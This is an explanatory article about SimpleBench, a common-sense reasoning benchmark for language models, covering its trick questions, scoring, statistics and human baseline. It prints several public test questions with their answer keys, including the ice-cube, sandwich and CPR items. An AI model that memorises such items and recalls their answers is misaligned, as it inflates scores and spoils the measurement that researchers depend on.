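# SimpleBench, a common-sense reasoning test for AI models with a human baseline

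## What SimpleBench asks, and how its questions are written

SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Philip, who runs the YouTube channel AI Explained, made it in 2024 with a co-author, Hemang. Its 213 questions look like ordinary puzzles, but the answers depend on plain facts about objects, time or people that a reader can easily miss among the numbers and gossip. At launch, according to the SimpleBench site, nine people averaged 83.7%, while the best of 13 models, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 41.7%. A later version of the SimpleBench introduction lists a score of 81.9% for the top model by then, Anthropic's Claude Fable, just below the human average.

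A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models. *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* (Science News, 2024) describes a popular one, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has some 16,000 multiple-choice questions meant to measure a model's knowledge. Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and that text may include a benchmark's questions and answers. A model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. Researchers call this contamination, and it inflates scores.

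Philip came to the subject after finding faults in MMLU while running his SmartGPT framework on it in August 2023, according to the forum post *Broken benchmark MMLU*. Some questions were missing crucial context, apparently through copy-and-paste errors, and others had ambiguous sets of answers or answers that were wrong. One reader replied that almost every dataset has some bad answers, and guessed that only 1 to 2% of MMLU's were bad.

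A year later he had his own test. Within a day of Meta releasing its model in July 2024, he made the video *Llama 405b*, in which he compared the model with four competitors on more than 100 private questions. An early SimpleBench project page, *Simple Bench*, was online by September. James David Clarke gives the technical report's date as 31 October 2024 in *Simple Bench Public*, his copy of the public questions on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets.

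SimpleBench drew attention partly because of its timing. Philip and Hemang wrote that by 2024 models were already beating non-specialists on the vast majority of text benchmarks, and increasingly beating experts. On SimpleBench, a person with a high-school education comfortably beat the models. In an essay for Freethink, *No, LLMs still can’t reason like humans. This simple test reveals why*, Philip set the models' mistakes beside forecasts from Goldman Sachs and the International Monetary Fund about the jobs AI might threaten. He said readers might be surprised at what the same models got wrong, but he did not say the forecasts were wrong.

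### The kinds of question

The authors sort their questions into three kinds. Questions about space and time depend on where objects end up and how long things take. In an example from the Freethink essay, one-armed Stephen puts a tomato, a potato and a carrot on a plate, spins the plate upside-down several times to inspect its underside, and then counts the vegetables still on top. The answer is none, because they all fell off. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, generally answered one or two. A public question about a 200-metre race depends on time. One elderly runner counts from -10 to 10 on the way, and another reads a long tweet. The third comes last because he climbs a tower high enough to look down on skyscraper roofs.

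Social intelligence questions are about how people would probably feel or behave. In one example, John returns from weeks on a boat without internet, and his ex-partner Jen tells him about her diet, her new dog, her fling with another man and a fast-approaching nuclear war. The news of the war would probably upset him most.

Some of the questions are trick questions. SimpleBench's term for resisting them is "linguistic adversarial robustness", which means roughly that a problem's wording should not mislead a model. One question reworks an old riddle in which you may ask one of two sisters a single question to find out which path leads to treasure. In the old version, one sister lies and the other tells the truth, so you need a roundabout question. In SimpleBench's version, Amy "always speaks mistruths" and Sam "always lies". Both sisters lie, so you can ask either one which path leads to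 the treasure and take the other path.

The options also include the indirect question, "What would your sister say?", which works too. The absent sister would name the wrong path, and the sister you ask would lie about that answer and name the right one. Philip and Hemang evidently anticipated this, because they added a rule that if two questions work, the shorter one is correct.

The published questions have no category labels, and some would fit more than one category. In one, John is alone in a bathroom, brushing his teeth and looking at a bald man in the mirror, who is John himself, when a lightbulb falls on the bald man's head. The question is whether John should text the man an apology, so it reads like a question about manners even though it also depends on recognizing the reflection.

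### Three public questions, step by step

Philip and Hemang have released the official wording of ten questions, the public set, on SimpleBench's *Try Yourself* page. Every question in the test has six options, labelled A to F.

The first question is about ice cubes in a frying pan. Beth puts in four at the start of the first minute, five at the start of the second, an unstated number at the start of the third and none in the fourth. She put in an average of five cubes a minute while the pan was "frying a crispy egg". How many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute? Artificial Analysis' *Public Simple Bench Questions* gives the options as 30, 0, 20, 10, 11 and 5.

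Anyone who has sat a maths exam will start on the average. Call the missing number *x*:

(4 + 5 + *x* + 0) / 4 = 5, so *x* = 11

Beth has therefore put 4 + 5 + 11 = 20 cubes in the pan by the end of the third minute, which is option C. The algebra is correct, but the answer is 0 because the pan is hot enough to fry an egg, so the ice melts. The distractors are wrong options written to attract someone who misses that fact. A solver who finishes the calculation gets 20, one who stops at *x* gets 11, and one who picks the average gets 5. The last eleven cubes have had only a minute in the pan and might not have melted entirely, but the question specifies "whole" cubes, which excludes any that are partly melted.

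The sandwich question requires thinking about how the objects would behave. Agatha stacks five ham sandwiches, without sauce or condiments, in Room A. She tapes the top surface of the uppermost one to the bottom of her walking stick and walks to Room B. The reader must work out how many whole sandwiches are now in each room. The tape holds only the top layer of the top sandwich, and without sauce to stick the layers together, the rest stays behind when she lifts the stick. Even if the whole sandwich came along, her first step would crush it under the stick. Either way, four whole sandwiches remain in Room A and none reaches Room B, which is option A. The option "All 5 whole sandwiches in Room B" is meant for someone who treats the stack as a single object stuck to the stick. "All 5 whole sandwiches in Room A" will tempt a reader who sees that the tape cannot carry a sandwich but forgets that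 the top one has come apart.

In the third, Peter needs CPR and his best friend Paul is the only person around. Their last text exchange was about Paul verbally attacking Peter, as a child, over an expensive Pokémon collection, and Paul stores all his texts in the cloud permanently. The question is whether Paul will help. In the copy of the public set on Weights & Biases, a platform developers use to log their experiments, the options include "probably not", "half-heartedly" and "pretend to". The answer is "definitely", because Peter may die without help and an old quarrel about trading cards is trivial by comparison. The five wrong options are plausible only to a reader who assumes that a detail must matter because it takes up so much of the story.

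In *A NotSo Simple Way to Beat Simple Bench*, Sane and McLean (2024), two engineers at Collins Aerospace, ran GPT-4o on the public set five times. It failed the ice cube and sandwich questions every time and got the CPR question right in three of the five runs. The only question it always got right is about three students eating from a shelf that holds five pieces of fruit. One boy eats the pear, another eats the apple "and three other fruits", and nothing is left for the third. Answering it takes careful counting but no knowledge of how fruit behaves. Ten questions are far too few to establish a pattern, but these results match what SimpleBench's authors would have predicted.

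### Why the authors think models fail

Their thesis, as first stated, was that "memorized knowledge" and "approximate reasoning retrieval" are "not always enough to answer basic questions just yet". Approximate reasoning retrieval means that a model has learned, along with facts, the rough shape of many pieces of reasoning that people have written down, and applies whichever one best fits the wording of a question. For example, if a question gives four numbers and an average, the model may use the algebra of averages.

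Philip put it more bluntly in the Freethink essay: "Language models model language, not reality." He argued that a model trained on text can do shockingly well on university exams because textbooks contain a good deal of physics, but that it gets stuck when a question's wording doesn't point to the answer. He thought models fail the plate question because phrases about biological accuracy lead them into the old debate over whether a tomato is a fruit, and because, unlike people, they cannot picture the plate turning over. He allowed that models might do noticeably better if they checked their reasoning before answering.

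A model may get these questions wrong because it has no working picture of the scene, or because it knows that ice melts in a hot pan but fails to notice that this matters. The second explanation seems the safer reading of the ice-cube question, since the fact about ice appears in many books. But the test can't distinguish between the two, because it records only a letter from A to F. A commenter on the forum post *Debunk the myth* wrote that models stumble on questions that closely resemble famous trick questions but have an easier answer, and that Simple Bench is "doing much the same thing". For the commenter, the important issue is whether the flaw affects more sophisticated work. The question about the sisters and their treasure fits the commenter's description of altered trick questions, but the one about sandwiches taped to a walking stick doesn't resemble any famous riddle.

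### What stays private

Philip kept most of the questions private so that models could not memorise the answers, as many people suspected they had done with other popular tests. He expected even the plate question to lose its value once models had trained on the text of his essay.

Ten more questions are public, in addition to the ten already mentioned. Weights & Biases' *Welcome AI Explained fans* page announced a public competition that challenged entrants to score 20 out of 20 on a SimpleBench set, and the further ten questions are online with their answers in Weights & Biases' *simple_bench_competition_hard_set*. More than nine-tenths of the test is still private.

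Most of SimpleBench's questions are private, so outsiders cannot audit them. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) audited the public questions of HellaSwag, an older common-sense test whose makers also wanted questions that people find trivial and models find hard. Using a language model as annotator, with human checks on a sample, they judged that 8% of the 10,042 questions had more than one correct option. When they deleted the question text and left only the answer options, about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. Nobody outside the project can run either check on SimpleBench's private questions, or find out how many questions belong to each of the three kinds.

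### Are the questions fair?

The most common complaint about puzzles like these is that they are ambiguous or reward guessing what the writer had in mind. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* page defines a question as ambiguous when its phrasing allows several valid interpretations but the answer key accepts only one.

By that standard, the three worked questions do fairly well. "Single-slice" could mean one slice of ham or one slice of bread, but either way the top layer comes off with the tape. "Definitely" is logically too strong, since Paul might panic, but no other option is more likely. The test's standard prompt, which Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page reproduces, also calls for the "most realistic" answer. The charge about guessing the setter's intent is stronger. Someone who knows that SimpleBench is full of tricks can skip the algebra and pick 0 for the ice cubes and 0 for the vegetables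 without picturing anything.

The sandwich question has a different fault. In the list of options that Sane and McLean print, C and E are identical: four whole sandwiches in Room B and one in Room A. Only one letter can be correct, so a test-wise reader can rule out both, which improves the odds of a blind guess from one in six to one in four. The list also omits the answer a careless reader would give, four in Room A and one in Room B. One of the duplicates was probably meant to be that answer, but somebody swapped the rooms. The mistake doesn't change the correct answer, but it removes the best distractor. Sane and McLean noticed that OpenAI's models flagged the inconsistency in the options and Claude did not.

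A worse case, in the competition's hard set, is a twist on the riddle of the surgeon who cannot operate on a boy because "he is my son". In the classic version the father has died and the surgeon is the boy's mother. In this version the mother has died, "in all senses of the word", so the surgeon should be the father, option C. The key beside the question instead gives A, "mother", which is the answer to the old riddle and the mistake the twist is meant to catch. The error may be in this copy and not in the key that Philip uses for the leaderboard, which outsiders cannot see.

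Philip defended the questions' quality on the early SimpleBench page, before most of this was public. He said they had been vetted by people with PhDs in several fields and by himself, who had exposed errors in MMLU. The human scores offer some support too. If most of the questions were badly ambiguous, nine people choosing among six options would not have agreed with the key more than four times in five. Neither argument rules out a few bad questions, even ones with flaws as obvious as two options that are the same. A few bad questions can affect rankings. The Stanford group reports that up to 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a widely used test of school mathematics, were flawed, and that after corrections the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place. The same rate in SimpleBench would be about eleven questions.

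## How a model is tested and scored

A program sends the model each of SimpleBench's 213 questions with its six options and a standard prompt. It then finds the letter the model chose and checks it against the answer key. The program runs the whole test five times, and the model's score is the average of those runs.

Philip runs the tests himself. In *Kimi K2-Thinking Simple Bench + AI Explained app*, an issue of his newsletter Signal to Noise, he introduced a page that gathers scores from many benchmarks. He said that Epoch AI and Scale AI had independently checked almost all of them, but the SimpleBench scores were an exception because they came from him. Epoch AI, a research organisation, includes SimpleBench in its own collection of benchmark results but copies the figures from the official site, so a matching score there is not a second measurement.

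### The prompt and the settings

The standard prompt on Epoch AI's SimpleBench page describes the model as "an expert at reasoning", asks it to think step by step and give the most realistic answer, and tells it to finish with "Final Answer" and a letter. Thinking step by step can help because a model bases each new word on the text so far, including its own intermediate results.

The prompt for OpenAI's o-series leaves out the step-by-step instruction. OpenAI trained these reasoning models to work through a problem at length before they answer. Philip said in a January 2025 video, *OpenAI Backtracks, Gunning for Superintelligence*, that OpenAI did not allow users to give o1 models this instruction, presumably to keep the models' reasoning hidden.

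Two settings, temperature and top-p, control how random a model's replies are. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for each candidate and draws one at random according to those probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a temperature close to 0 makes the model nearly always choose the most likely candidate. SimpleBench uses 0.7, which favours the more likely candidates somewhat, so two candidates with probabilities of 80% and 20% would change to about 88% and 12%. Its top-p setting of 0.95 limits the draw to the most likely candidates that together make up 95% of the probability.

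Because of these random draws, a model can start its reasoning differently each time and reach a different answer. Sane and McLean saw models get a question right four times out of five, and blamed some of the misses on a bad first step caused by a high temperature.

Philip's method for testing recent models is less clear. Epoch AI notes that nobody can control the temperature of o-series models, and the SimpleBench site makes an exception for the "o1 series". A later version of the site, from after Claude Fable took first place, still lists only that exception. It doesn't specify whether newer reasoning models use these settings or how long they may reason.

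Many reasoning models let the user choose an effort level, which sets how much work the model does before answering. SimpleBench's leaderboard from late 2025 gives this level for some models but not for others, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which ranked first at the time. The level can affect a model's score. OpenAI's o1 scored 40.1% on high effort and 36.7% on medium, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 46.4% with extended thinking and 44.9% without it. When the level is missing, readers can't tell whether one model scored higher than another because it reasons better or because it spent longer thinking.

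### Averaging five runs

AVG@5, the leaderboard score, is a model's average accuracy over five runs. Sane and McLean published GPT-4o's results for the ten public questions. In five runs, the model got three, two, two, one and two questions right, or 10 correct answers out of 50, so its AVG@5 on these questions is 20%. A single run could have given 10% or 30%.

On the full test, five runs produce 1,065 answers. The score is the average across the runs, so a question that a model gets right in two of the five counts as two-fifths of a question. Counting only each model's best attempt would reward lucky guesses. A score based on the majority of the five runs was also tried, but Sane and McLean found that it consistently agreed with the average.

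The reasoning earns no marks. Clarke points out that a multiple-choice test is easy to automate because a program only has to extract the letter and doesn't need a second model as a judge. The drawback is that a model can get no marks because of a slip at the end of good reasoning, or full marks for choosing the right letter after a bad argument.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

Someone who guesses blindly among six options will get about one question in six right, or 16.7%. Chance correction rescales the score so that blind guessing counts as 0% and a perfect paper still counts as 100%:

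corrected score = (score − 1/6) ÷ (5/6)

The correction lowers a raw score of 79.6% to 75.5%. Some data sites list corrected scores, so their SimpleBench figures are lower than the official ones. The correction never changes the order of the models, but it widens every gap by a fifth. The human baseline drops from 83.7% to 80.4% and o1-preview's score from 41.7% to 30.0%, so the gap at launch grows from 42 points to about 50. Comparing a corrected model score with the uncorrected human baseline is a mistake, because it would make a model with a raw score of 79.6% seem 8 points behind people when the gap between the raw scores is 4 points.

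The formula turns GPT-4o's 17.8% into about 1%, as if it had guessed almost everything. But the formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, and GPT-4o's results don't fit that assumption. GPT-4o answered the fruit-shelf question correctly every time, which a blind guesser would do about once in 7,776 attempts, and it got seven other public questions wrong every time. A score close to chance can therefore come from a model that understands some questions and is consistently misled by the distractors in others.

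GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%, which the correction turns into about −7%. Over five runs, blind guessing would almost never give such a low score. The most likely explanation is that the distractors attract the model, as intended. The model may also prefer certain answer letters, which Myrzakhan, Bsharat and Shen (2024), in *Open-LLM-Leaderboard*, describe as a common problem with multiple-choice tests. It would then score below chance if those letters were rarely correct. Shuffling the options between runs would help to separate the two explanations.

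GPT-4o's poor result surprised Philip and Hemang. The older GPT-4 Turbo scored 25.1%. They suggested that OpenAI had optimised GPT-4o for industrial uses such as maths and coding, and that this had weakened its broader reasoning. That would fit GPT-4o's failures on the ice-cube question, which can look like an algebra problem.

### How much a few points mean

The 213 questions are a sample of all the questions of this kind that the authors could have written. With a different 213, every model would have scored a little differently. The standard error is a measure of how much. For a score *p* on *n* questions, it is at most

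√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For a model that scores 86.6%, the standard error is √(0.866 × 0.134 ÷ 213), or about 2.3 points. The 95% range extends about twice that in each direction, from 82.0% to 91.2%. The human baseline of 83.7% is inside that range, even before allowing for error in the human figure. The true error may be slightly smaller, because the formula assumes that a model gets each question either right in all five runs or wrong in all five.

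Repeating the test reduces the effect of random variation between runs, but not the error that comes from using a small set of questions. In Sane and McLean's results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 52% and o1-preview scored 34% over five runs on the ten public questions. On the full test, they scored 41.4% and 41.7%. Claude got the same four public questions right in every run, so more runs on those ten questions would probably not have removed its misleading lead.

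The difference between 41.4% and 41.7% is about three answers out of 1,065, far too few to rank one model above the other. Since all models take the same questions, comparing two models question by question would be more precise than comparing their averages, but the leaderboard only gives the averages.

### How much a better prompt helps

Many viewers told Philip that models like o1 would get all the questions right if he changed the prompt. He and Hemang had already tried a prompt designed for SimpleBench on some of the models. It brought "slight improvements", and they concluded that the models had fundamental limitations that a prompt could not fix.

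In January 2025, Philip invited his viewers to enter the 20-question competition with Weights & Biases. Entrants could choose from a list of approved models, change settings such as temperature, and rewrite the prompt. The first person to score 20 out of 20 would win a pair of Meta Ray-Ban glasses. If nobody did so by 31 January, the highest scorer would win them. Prompts could include general advice, such as telling the model that these were trick questions or promising it a large tip, but not answers or hints about particular questions. Philip's own prompts had scored 12 or 13, and he said he would be very impressed by 18.

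Philip reported in his video *o3-mini and the “AI War”* that the leading prompt was scoring 18 out of 20 with less than ten hours to go.

That is much more than a slight improvement, but the two results are hard to compare. Entrants could read the 20 questions, see which ones their model missed, and adjust the prompt until it did better, so a prompt can follow the rules and still fit those questions unusually well. The best of many entries is also likely to owe its score partly to luck. To find out how good the prompt was, Philip would have to run it on the private questions, which the entrants had never seen.

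Sane and McLean's December 2024 experiment shows in more detail where a gain can come from. They prompted GPT-4o to reason one step at a time and consider real-world factors that might affect the solution. After each step, they used a second prompt to make the model check the step for consistency and agreement with physical laws, and revise it if necessary. They used a third prompt to make the model look for mistaken assumptions across whole chains of reasoning, and it could return to the start if it found any. Finally, the model chose the most consistent chain.

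With this method, GPT-4o's score on the public set rose from 20% to 36%, and Claude 3 Opus's from 22% to 42%. Each figure is based on 50 answers, and Sane and McLean warned that the results were highly variable. Half of GPT-4o's net gain came from the ice-cube question, which it got right four times out of five. It also got the sandwich question right twice, but it still got five of the ten questions wrong every time. If the ten questions are treated as a sample, the 16-point gain has a standard error of about 9 points, so the gain could easily be much smaller on the full test. The method also uses far more computing than generating a single reply.

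### Is it fair to warn a model?

The standard prompt already contains a hint, because having to choose the "most realistic" answer gives a model some reason to consider the hot pan before it starts on the algebra. Sane and McLean's prompts gave a stronger hint, since reminding a model about physical laws is close to telling it that the ice melts.

One argument for warning a model that a question may contain a catch is that it helps show why the model fails. The warning should help much more if the model overlooks a fact it knows than if it can't picture the scene. GPT-4o's improvement on the ice cube question suggests that it had the knowledge but failed to use it. The five questions that stayed at zero may need something that a warning can't supply.

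The argument against a warning is that people who use these models usually won't know there is a catch. Someone who asks an assistant for help with a plan wants it to notice a fact they overlooked without being prompted. A warning also encourages a model to pick 0 without thinking about the scene.

Philip's example from the launch of the competition guards against that shortcut. Hussain is in a park, a couple of football fields away from a laptop showing a letter that changes at random every second. He has a remote control that can make the letter as large as he likes, but he has always had trouble telling W from M. How likely is he to guess the current letter? The answer is 1/26, because he is much too far away to read a laptop screen, whatever the size of the font, and can only guess. OpenAI's o1 Pro chose 25/26, or 96%, which would be right if he could see the screen, since he would be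 sure of 24 letters and have an even chance with the other two. A model that suspects a trick but doesn't think it through may well choose 0%, another wrong option.

The plain prompt is the better choice for the leaderboard because the test is meant to measure whether a model notices the deciding fact by itself. Scores from prompts that include a warning are also useful, as long as they appear separately.

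### What would change without the options

Wang, Jiang and colleagues observe in *OmniBench* that most benchmarks use multiple-choice questions or short answers. People rarely give a chatbot six possible answers with their question, so an open-ended version of SimpleBench, with the same questions and no options, would be closer to ordinary use. It would also make blind guessing nearly useless, so scores would not need correcting for chance, and a model's preference for certain answer letters would no longer affect its score.

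It is harder to predict whether removing the answer options would make the questions more difficult. The options can mislead a model, but they also give clues. In the ice-cube question, seeing 0 on the list might make a solver consider how the pan could be empty. Without the list, a solver would lose that clue, and a model that does the algebra would still get 20. In the CPR question, however, removing the options would remove the misleading suggestion that Paul will help "half-heartedly".

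Some questions would need new marking rules if models wrote their own answers. In the riddle about the two lying sisters, the rule that favours the shorter question makes little sense if a model can write its own question. In the CPR question, a model might write "almost certainly", and somebody would have to decide whether that is as good as "definitely". A person would need a long time to mark 1,065 answers per model, and a language model used as a marker could make mistakes, perhaps because the same trick misleads it.

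An open-ended test would also let a model reply with a question, which the current format doesn't allow. In February 2025, Philip tried about eight SimpleBench questions on OpenAI's research agent and described the result in his video *Deep Research by OpenAI*. The agent usually replied with four or five questions, even when he begged it to answer. He couldn't decide whether this was annoying or a sign of intelligence, but he saw no real improvement in the answers he did get. Sane and McLean thought that models should be able to ask when something is unclear. That would be sensible in an assistant, but in a test the tester's replies could give away the trick. Philip gave up when he found that he was more or less solving the puzzles for the agent.

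Scores from an open-ended version could not be compared directly with the human baseline, because the people tested for the baseline chose each answer from six options.

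## How the human baseline was measured, and what it can support

SimpleBench's human baseline of 83.7% comes from only nine people. In a passage of their technical report quoted by Clarke, Philip and Hemang explain that as a small, self-funded team they "lacked the resources to recruit enough volunteers" for statistically robust averages. Epoch AI calls the baseline provisional on its SimpleBench page. The small sample matters a great deal when judging a model within three points of the baseline, though it hardly mattered when the best model was 42 points behind.

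### Who took the test

Tabbit, a company that makes a web browser, describes the procedure on its SimpleBench page from September 2026. The nine participants were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and each answered 25 randomly selected questions. The procedure did not control for IQ or general reasoning ability. Tabbit marks the page as unverified because it could not recheck the original source. The numbers are also not quite consistent.

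If nine people each answered 25 questions, there would be 225 answers. An average of 83.6% would mean 188 were correct, and 84.0% would mean 189, so no whole number of correct answers gives the human baseline of 83.7%. Either some participants answered more or fewer than 25 questions, or someone rounded an intermediate figure. It is safer to say that they answered about 25 each.

Tabbit also reports that the nine people covered all of the 200-odd questions. With 225 answers, that is possible only if the organisers divided the questions among them with hardly any repeats. If each person had independently drawn 25 at random, nobody would have seen about a third of the 213 questions. Epoch AI reports only that the nine took "some of the questions". Either way, there was on average about one human answer per question.

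On an early version of the SimpleBench site, Philip wrote that English-speaking people, even smart high-schoolers, "can score 90%+". This could be true even if the average is 83.7%. Scoring above 90% on a 25-question test takes at least 23 correct answers. Someone whose true level is 83.7% would manage that about one time in five, so one or two out of nine such people would probably score above 90%.

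But 90% was too high as a guess at the average, and other testers' guesses have been further off. *Evaluation of medium-large Language Models at zero-shot closed book generative question answering* (2023) predicted that people would score around 90% on its questions, some of which were trick questions. Its 87 participants, none of them native English speakers, averaged 70.1%.

### How precise 83.7% is

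If the 225 answers were all independent, the standard error of the human baseline would be

√(0.837 × 0.163 ÷ 225) ≈ 2.5 points

and the 95% range would run from about 79% to 88.5%.

That range is too narrow, because the answers came in nine batches. A careful reader will do well on most of their 25 questions and a tired one will do badly on most of theirs. So 25 answers from one person reveal less about people in general than one answer from each of 25 people. How much less depends on how far people differ. If σ is the standard deviation of people's true scores, the standard error becomes

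√([σ² + (0.837 × 0.163 − σ²) ÷ 25] ÷ 9)

If the standard deviation were 8 points, about two-thirds of people would have true scores between 76% and 92%. The standard error would then be 3.6 points, and the 95% range would be roughly 77% to 91%.

The 8 points are only an illustration. The nine individual scores would allow an actual estimate of the spread, but the SimpleBench site lists only their average. The forum post *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right* criticises reporting only an average, since anyone who does so must already have the individual scores. Without those scores, a reader who learns that a model is 20% better than the average person can't tell whether it is at the 60th percentile or ahead of geniuses.

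Neither range accounts for bias in who took part. People who volunteer for a reasoning test may like puzzles more than most, and recruiting more volunteers would not correct for that.

### Has a model beaten people?

In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a SimpleBench score of 86.6%, which is 2.9 points above the human baseline. Both figures have sampling error. The model's standard error is about 2.3 points, so the standard error of the gap is

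√(2.5² + 2.3²) ≈ 3.4 points

The gap is smaller than its standard error. If people and the model were equally good at such questions, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about four times in ten. Allowing for the nine batches weakens the evidence further.

The same caution applies to SimpleBench's earlier claim that people still outperformed Claude Fable, which scored 81.9%. That gap was 1.8 points, half its standard error. GPT-6 Astra and the human baseline are even closer, at 83.6% and 83.7%. One answer out of 225 is worth 0.44 points, so one more wrong human answer could have reversed their order.

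If the claim is only about these 213 questions, Fable 5.1's score is almost exact, because it answered all of them five times. But the human figure still has error, and 2.9 points is still only slightly more than one standard error.

More participants would settle that narrower claim. If 86.6% and 83.7% were the true figures, the gap would reach the usual 95% threshold with about 25 people answering 25 questions each, or about 53 people if their abilities differ as much as in the illustration above. For a claim about everyday reasoning questions in general, Philip would have to write more questions, because the model's own error of 2.3 points is already too large no matter how many people take part.

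### What the wrong answers could mean

A score of 83.7% on 225 answers means about 37 were wrong. Some errors were presumably slips or lapses of attention, and in other cases the trick probably fooled people as it does models. Participants may also have read a question in a sensible way that the answer key doesn't allow, which is the ambiguity complaint. One answer per question isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

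The explanation matters because it determines the highest score a good reasoner could expect. If all 37 were slips or successful tricks, a careful solver could reach 100%. Disputed questions would lower that maximum. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, about a different test, points out that when a task has several legitimate answers, even an ideal solver will average 50% or less on it. If a share *d* of SimpleBench's questions had two equally good answers, the highest expected score would be 1 − *d*/2. Disputed questions could explain the whole human shortfall only if *d* were about 33%, or some 70 questions.

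The public questions are nowhere near that bad. If 5% of the answer keys were wrong, as in the worst estimate for GSM8K, the ceiling would be 95%. The ceiling seems most likely to be in the nineties, so a score of 86.6% probably leaves room for improvement.

Giving each question to ten people would help identify the disputed ones. Careless mistakes would scatter across questions and options, while wrong answers to a disputed question would cluster on one option. A good distractor would also cause clustering, so the testers would have to explain the intended answer and ask whether the participant accepts it. Someone who forgot that the frying pan was hot will usually accept it, unlike someone with a real objection.

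Researchers can also look for flawed questions without recruiting anyone. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a statistical method that flags questions that unusually many models get wrong. Across nine popular benchmarks, more than 80% of the questions it flagged had demonstrable flaws. In 2024 the method might well have flagged good SimpleBench questions, since Philip wrote them to be hard for models. It would be more useful now that several models score above 80%, because a question they all get wrong is worth rechecking.

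### How far people disagree about common sense

Questions about everyday life are especially open to dispute. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) used ratings of 4,407 statements by 2,046 people. Each person said whether they agreed with 50 random statements and whether they thought most others would, so each statement had about 23 raters. Of the 21 people who rated "eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed. People differed so much in how often they agreed with the majority, and in how well they predicted the majority view, that Nguyen and colleagues thought it unreasonable to compare models with a single level of human performance. They also cite audits in which new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of the answers in common-sense benchmarks.

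Most of SimpleBench's published questions are less open to opinion than a proverb about success; for example, ice melts in a hot pan regardless of what most people think. The finding is more relevant to the social questions, such as the one about which piece of news would upset John most.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, 2025) deliberately chose benchmarks of that more subjective kind. They gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks, and the answers matched the keys 69.7% of the time on average. Agreement was 88% for simple ethical questions but 45% for judging whether a remark was supportive, where guessing would give 50%. SimpleBench's human baseline of 83.7% is respectable by comparison.

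Nguyen and colleagues also compared people with models more fairly, by scoring every model on the particular 50 statements that each person had seen. Doing the same on SimpleBench would mean comparing each participant's score with a model's score on the same 25 or so questions, so nobody would seem better or worse because they happened to get easy or hard ones. Nine comparisons would still be few, but they would show how many of the nine people the model had beaten, which an average doesn't show.

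### How test conditions change human scores

Human scores also depend on how people take the test. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) re-examined an experiment in which people had scored 90% on short reading puzzles and seemed to understand them better than models did. In one puzzle, Mary kisses Cleo and Alice, and the question is whether Mary was kissed. Goldberg and colleagues gave the same puzzles to 120 people. Half could see the statement and the question together and scored 85.2%. The other half could not go back to the statement after seeing the question and scored 73.0%, below GPT-4's 81%.

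They concluded that the original experiment had overestimated people. That is debatable, because a model has the whole text available while it answers, so a person who may reread is more comparable to it. But a change of page layout changed the human score by 12 points, four times the gap between Fable 5.1 and the SimpleBench baseline. Some of the answers marked wrong were also reasonable. According to the answer key, Mary was not kissed, but a reader may well suppose that Alice or Cleo kissed her back.

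*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, includes a checklist for human baselines that also suits SimpleBench. Testers who follow it report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They also report performance statistics, differences between the human and AI tests, and the test conditions, including the resources participants could use.

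The SimpleBench site gives the number of participants and their average score, and refers readers to the technical report for the method. Tabbit's description adds the participants' qualifications and the number of questions each answered, but doesn't mention a time limit, payment or permitted aids. Models answer every question five times, whereas each participant answered a small share of the questions, apparently once.

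It would also help to know how the participants' instructions were worded. The models are told to pick the "most realistic" answer. A participant who wasn't told this might reject "definitely" in the CPR question and lose a mark for misreading the task, even though their reasoning was sound. Ying and colleagues warn testers to distinguish misreadings of the task from errors in reasoning.

### What larger studies found

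Small panels are common. The human baseline in *Thinking in Structures* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, comes from six adults who answered 1,000 questions between them. Larger panels are more expensive. The human evaluation for *SCoRE* (2025), a common-sense test in Chinese and English, cost about $10,000, and its organisers split each set of 60 questions into four questionnaires to help participants concentrate.

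Philip and Hemang named *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) as their ideal study. It measured human performance on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The H-ARC researchers recruited 1,729 people online and gave most of them five random puzzles each, so about 11 people tried each of the 800 puzzles.

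An earlier study had measured human accuracy at 83.8%, almost the same as SimpleBench's figure, but it used only 40 puzzles from the easier half. LeGris and colleagues found an average of 76.2% on all 400 puzzles in that half and 64.2% on the harder half. Because many participants dropped out, the researchers also calculated what the averages would have been if the dropouts had failed all their remaining puzzles or solved them all. For the harder half, that gave a range of 55.9% to 68.9%.

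Testing several people on each puzzle also made it possible to separate hard puzzles from impossible ones. Of the 800 puzzles, 790 were solved by at least one person, so most failures were due to the solver rather than a broken puzzle. The averages also depend on the scoring rules, which allow three attempts per puzzle. On the first attempt alone, people solved 59.9% of the easier half and 47.8% of the harder half.

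ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series, uses game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. According to ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public took part in person at a testing centre in San Francisco and were paid about $130 each, plus $5 for every environment they solved. About ten people tried each environment. Participants received the same information as the AI systems, and neither group was told that it was an ARC test.

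Even with all these data, the foundation had to decide which human to use as the standard. It first compared each model's efficiency with that of the second-best player on each level, then switched to the median player because one lucky run could distort the comparison. This choice can change the baseline a lot. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that the leaderboard for the previous test listed people at 100%, although the technical paper implied an average of about 53%. SimpleBench's plain average is easier to interpret.

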